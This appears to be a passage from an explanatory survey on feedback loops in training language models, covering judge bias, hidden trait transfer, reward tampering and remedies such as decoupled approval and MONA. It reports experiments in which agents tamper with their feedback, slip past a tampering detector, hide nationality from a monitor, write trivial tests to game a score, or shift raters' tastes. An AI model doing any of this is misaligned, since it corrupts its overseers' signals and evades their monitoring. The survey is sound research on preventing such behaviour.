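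Imitating a model's text can also affect the imitator's score later, when the judge comes from the same line as that model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

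The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers being compared, as a proportion of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini. Further tests with this pair varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

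| Writer of the student's training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's text, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The middle rows matter most for a line of models. In them, the judge's habits passed to one model and then from it to a second, which the judge favoured almost as much as the first.

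The effect isn't universal. With GPT-4o and Llama as judges, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Because the score compares two judges, it would also be near zero if both favored the same habits. Questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, showed the least leakage.

The training method also made a large difference. When the students were trained with DPO, which used the large models' verdicts rather than their text, the score fell to 5.2%. When a student only saw a few example answers in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the score was slightly negative. Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no safe threshold.

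The judges mostly couldn't identify their own students' writing, so their preference for it didn't depend on recognising it. The writing did have distinguishing features, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students' text apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

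Li and colleagues tested finished models and didn't use the judges' scores as rewards. In training, the bonus would mostly cancel out between two responses from the same policy, as with self-preference in a fixed judge, unless one response had more of the inherited style. A developer who uses the same model line for both example answers and verdicts may therefore teach the model a habit and then reward it.

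### Traits carried by unrelated data

Style is visible in training data, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this result. In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

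Nief and colleagues found that the effect was real but fragile in the open models they tested, and that it depended partly on how the student was trained. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The size of the correction depends on a setting called the rank. The trait passed on best at intermediate ranks, and weakly or not at all at very low and very high ones. It disappeared when training could change all the weights.

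The effect also depended on the instructions the student was given. A Qwen model originally chose a wolf 8.9% of the time. After training at the best rank on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it chose a wolf 50.4% of the time with the same standing instructions as in training, 12.9% with no instructions, and 19.9% with instructions that called it ChatGPT. Some traits, including a preference for dolphins, never passed to the student, and Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect at all.

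The title is slightly stronger than the experiments support. Cloud and colleagues got strong, consistent results with OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. Nief and colleagues could explain only the cases they could inspect.

When a trait does pass on, filtering may not stop it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher's bias survived the removal of every explicit reference to it, and no tested way of cleaning or checking the data worked reliably. Jürß and Liò compared a suspect dataset with clean answers to see which topics it leaned towards. This scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI could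 search for the word "goblin" once it knew what to look for, but a word search wouldn't find a habit that leaves no telltale words.

All these transfers go through example data, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one that goes through the reward. A judge with an assigned trait scored a student's own outputs, and the student sometimes acquired the trait though it never read anything the judge had written. The judge's scores reflected slight, incidental preferences, such as for the letters in the name of its favourite animal, and in some students training on those scores happened to strengthen the trait too. The transfer depended on the particular pair of models, and it could fail if the researchers replaced the judge or only the sentence that gave it its persona. They could partly predict the transfer before training from how the judge scored the student's candidate answers.

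The experiment covered only the transfer of a trait from judge to student, which is one link in a possible loop. If a developer built the next judge from a student that had acquired the trait, the trait could influence the reward again and pass to another student.

### The four questions for a judge from the model's line

The policy's outputs reach the evaluator by design. In self-rewarding training, the same weights generate and score responses, so each update to the policy also changes the judge. With majority voting, each response helps determine the label it is scored against. The change persists in the weights, and the changed judge then trains the same model, which closes the loop. Researchers have run this loop with real language models, not only in simulations. Their evidence from long training is mainly for majority voting, where models collapse into answers that agree with each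 other but are wrong.

The answer to the third question is different in the goblin case. The model's outputs reached a successor's training data, but according to OpenAI they were used as text to imitate, not as part of a reward. Preference leakage and hidden traits show that a model's habits can pass from one generation to the next, though no one has traced a habit through to a later reward.

None of these methods rewards a response for making the next judge more favourable. DPO learns from one pair of responses at a time, and majority voting rewards agreement with the current vote. The incentive to shape the judge therefore stays hidden, as it does when a developer retrains a reward model on human labels. But a judge that has picked up the same habit as the policy is likely to approve of it, whereas human labels can contradict it.

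## Design choices that cut a loop, and their costs

To keep a model's influence out of its reward, a developer must make the answer to at least one of the four questions "no". The developer can score something other than the output that may have swayed the evaluator, use evaluators whom earlier outputs haven't changed, keep later judgements out of training, or avoid crediting earlier outputs for later rewards. The last option leaves the loop in place and only stops training from rewarding the model for using it.

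### Scoring an action the model didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes decoupled approval, which separates the action that affects the world from the action that gets a score. At each step, the policy independently samples two actions, $a$ and $k$. It carries out $a$, and a supervisor scores how good $k$ would be, including its later consequences. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely. If $a$ interferes with the supervisor, the interference changes the score of $k$, which did not cause it.

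Suppose that the supervisor's true approval of $k$ in state $s$ is $\delta(s,k)$, and that interference adds an amount $c$ to the next score, whichever action that score is about. The average policy-gradient update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

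The last factor is zero because one action's probability can rise only if others fall. So on average, the policy learns as if nobody had interfered.

For example, suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next score. If a policy does each half the time and is scored on the action it took, honest work scores 1 and tampering scores 5. With decoupling, the bonus depends on the action the policy took, not the action being scored, so it averages 2.5 for both. Honest work then scores 3.5 on average, and tampering scores 2.5.

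Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
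| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing long-term rewards with one-step approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed at least half of the remaining tampering. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was far more reliable than a person's would be.

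An assistant could use the same trick by sending a user one reply and asking her to rate another. If the first reply put her in a generous mood, it would raise her rating of any second reply equally, so the effect would cancel out. But she has to read the second reply to rate it, so any flattery in it still affects her rating, unlike in the apple world, where asking about a push doesn't move a block.

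Decoupling is also a poor defence against acquired tastes. The proof fails if taking an action raises the score of that same kind of action, as happens when raters grow used to a style. In the earlier example of two answering styles, a decoupled learner still switches to style B once more than a fifth of the raters have seen it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work. They also note that people may find it harder to judge an action without seeing its results.

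### Evaluators whom earlier outputs haven't changed

Rotating raters reduces $f$, the share of labels that come from changed raters. If every rater leaves after one batch, nobody carries a taste from one batch to the next. But new raters spend their early batches mostly on calibration, and a developer that replaces everyone must pay for those batches again. Replacing only some of the raters is cheaper. If the developer replaces a random quarter of them before each batch, the average rater will eventually have worked on three earlier batches. If it replaces half, the average falls to one.

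Rotating raters can't remove influence that new raters have already picked up elsewhere, for instance by using the assistant at home. In Chen and colleagues' data, voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

A company can pay people who don't use the assistant to judge a sample of its answers. If their judgements replace user ratings in training, the assistant's effect on its users no longer reaches the reward through those ratings. However, these outsiders have to guess what users wanted, as contracted raters do. They may also be unrepresentative, since people who avoid a product as popular as ChatGPT may want different things from it than its users do.

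A fixed reference set is a collection of saved answers that raters judge again in every round. Since the answers stay the same, a lasting change in the verdicts must come from the raters or their instructions. If raters preferred the warmer answer in 50% of the saved pairs last spring and prefer it in 53% now, the developer can subtract the corresponding shift of 0.12 from the reward model's score for warmth. Measuring such a small shift takes thousands of judgements, and returning raters may remember the pairs, so the developer would need several equivalent sets.

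The saved pairs can only reveal changes in raters' taste for things the pairs contain. Pairs saved before OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins would probably include few in which only one answer had a goblin. Correcting for a shift in taste also assumes the old standard was better, which is wrong if the raters have learned to spot mistakes.

### Keeping later judgements out of training

Freezing the labels or reward model stops any later change in the raters from reaching the policy. But the reward model then becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Retraining the reward model reduced this problem in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

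The page-length example, in which raters first want two pages but adapt to what they read, roughly shows what freezing the reward model gains and loses. If the reward model is accurate at every length, freezing it keeps a foresighted policy at two pages, which scores 4 by the raters' original standard. Retraining lets the policy move to three pages, which scores 3, so freezing gains one point. If the reward model can only multiply length by a weight, training it on two-page answers sets the weight at 2. A frozen model then gives every extra page two more points, and only the drift penalty stops the answers from growing. With retraining, a one-step policy settles at six pages, which is bad but finite. Freezing is therefore safest when the reward model is already good or the policy won't move far.

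Freezing also preserves whatever the evaluators believed at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy under the frozen reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he later loses interest by chance, to try to convert him back.

User ratings can stay out of the reward and still warn the developer of problems. This is worth considering because a measure that works well for monitoring can stop working when a model trains against it, as happened in the experiment with apples. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it detected every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. It never interrupted the agent whose feedback was out of reach. They then added the network's output to another agent's reward as a penalty and ended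 any episode it flagged. The new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

Monitoring also has to stay separate from choosing releases, because picking the candidate with the best ratings brings back the selection that training left out. Using ratings only to reject a candidate makes this selection weaker. If five candidates' effects on ratings are normally distributed, the best will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the company instead rejects the worst and picks among the other four for unrelated reasons, its choice will average 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, a quarter as much. Ignoring ratings altogether would remove this remaining selection, but the company would lose its most direct evidence of whether people find the product useful.

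### Moving learners between environments

Standard RLHF already doesn't credit a model for its effects on later labels, but selection between whole models can restore that credit. This happened when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to one-step learners. Their remedy, context swapping, runs the learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit.

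In a prisoner's dilemma where learners move between copies of the environment, a learner that cooperates leaves its successor a copy where defecting earns 0.5. The successor then scores higher than the cooperator, so selection stops favouring cooperation. This works only if there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection. Otherwise, a learner could return to a copy it has changed before it is compared with the others.

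In both of Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, context swapping brought the results close to those without selection, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in a population of ten with selection at every step. Context swapping didn't work well in their simulated news service.

A company could do something similar in an A/B test by giving each group of users a different candidate every day. Users changed by one candidate would then affect the others' results too. But the company could no longer tell which candidate kept people coming back over a month, and users would have an assistant whose manner changed daily.

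### Ignoring what happens through the evaluator

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing an agent's credit for effects that occur through "delicate" parts of the world, while keeping credit for other effects. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs and a rater's standards might be examples.

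Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by $\mathcal{U}(a; Z_a)$, the total reward that follows when the delicate part, $Z$, responds to the action. A path-specific objective uses $\mathcal{U}(a; Z_{\bar a})$ instead. The action has its usual effects on everything else, but $Z$ develops as it would have under some default action $\bar a$, so changing $Z$ can't raise the score.

The paper's first example is an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. An assistant trained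 like this would have no reason to change its raters' tastes, but would still follow those tastes if they changed.

Working out $Z_{\bar a}$ is difficult because experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps. The developer also needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default policy, assuming a rule for how $Z$ changes by itself, or holding $Z$ at its current value. For an assistant, the developer could roughly estimate how standards would have developed without the new model by having some raters read only an older model's answers.

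They tried all three options in the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one against estimates of what readers' interests would have been by default. In 100 runs per method, every version reduced the final change in readers' interests but did not eliminate it. Accuracy fell only a little, and training took less than 15% longer.

### Approval without hindsight

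A one-step learner may be poor at long tasks, because it gets no credit for groundwork. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to fix this with myopic optimisation and non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action $a_i$ by its own reward plus the later rewards that follow, while their method scores it by

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The learner can still lay groundwork, but only the kind that the overseer recognises as useful in advance.

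The method was tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was scored on those tests. A judge model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. This is a small closed loop, because the model's own tests helped determine its program's score.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With the new method, the reward was lower and the programs were better. Both methods scored each step the same way and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second.

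In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with one-step credit didn't use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

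The approval must not depend on what happened. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the rewrite, the hidden signals returned. An assistant's developer would have the same problem if they used whether the user returned the next day as the "forecast", because that would credit an answer for changing the user.

The forecast also limits what the model can learn. The paper's example is AlphaGo's Move 37, a brilliant Go move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer with only human foresight would probably not have approved it. Partly for this reason, the researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They also say the method can't prevent sycophancy, since a single flattering answer can win approval immediately.

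Of the tests of the four methods, these two *MONA* tasks are the closest to assistant training, though each task had only two steps. The experiments on decoupled approval, context swapping and path-specific objectives used simulated worlds or small numerical problems. Researchers have also tried foresighted policy optimisation, safety data and judge filtering on small language models. None of these experiments included human raters whose standards could change during training.

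### Drift without an incentive

In the news simulation, where seeing a topic makes readers more interested in it, even random recommendations changed their interests a little. An accurate recommender changes them more because it keeps showing each reader the same topics. Context swapping reduced the change at first by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and readers' interests ended up changing more. A recommender can therefore change readers' interests even when it earns its reward entirely by predicting clicks well.

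Removing an incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already hear many competing views. A rater who reads one assistant's answers all day has less of this protection. A developer can hardly prove that raters are stable, though finding a harmful change would show that they are not.

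A model may also influence people through habits it learned in pretraining. Penalising every change in the raters would discourage this, but would also discourage answers that teach them something.

### Whose standards should count

Carroll and colleagues argue that the trouble goes deeper than the training algorithm, because a developer still has to choose which version of a changing person should judge the system. They compared eight answers and found a case where each one fails:

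| Objective | Whose standards apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system changed them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | Can still reward unwanted influence |
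| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, one step at a time | Allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

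Among the remedies above, freezing a reward model resembles the table's initial reward, one-step training is its myopic reward, and the path-specific method is close to its natural-shifts reward.

A fixed standard can still reward changing someone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet even though he knows it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his original wishes will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. Natural-shifts reward has the same result because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

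ParetoUD is their own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as a policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward, judged by the standards $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This permits some influence, such as a tutor changing how a student thinks, if both the earlier and the later student prefer the lessons to having no tutor. But in Bob's case, the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theory, so doing nothing is the system's only option.

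The eight failures come from small invented cases, which show that each objective can go wrong but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows every version of the person and how each one arises, so the problem would be harder for a real developer. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without settling the question. The choice of standard should matter least for answers that can be checked. A rater who has grown fond of confident prose will usually still recognize that a wrong tax figure is wrong, but she may judge a warm answer about a quarrel differently than she would have before.
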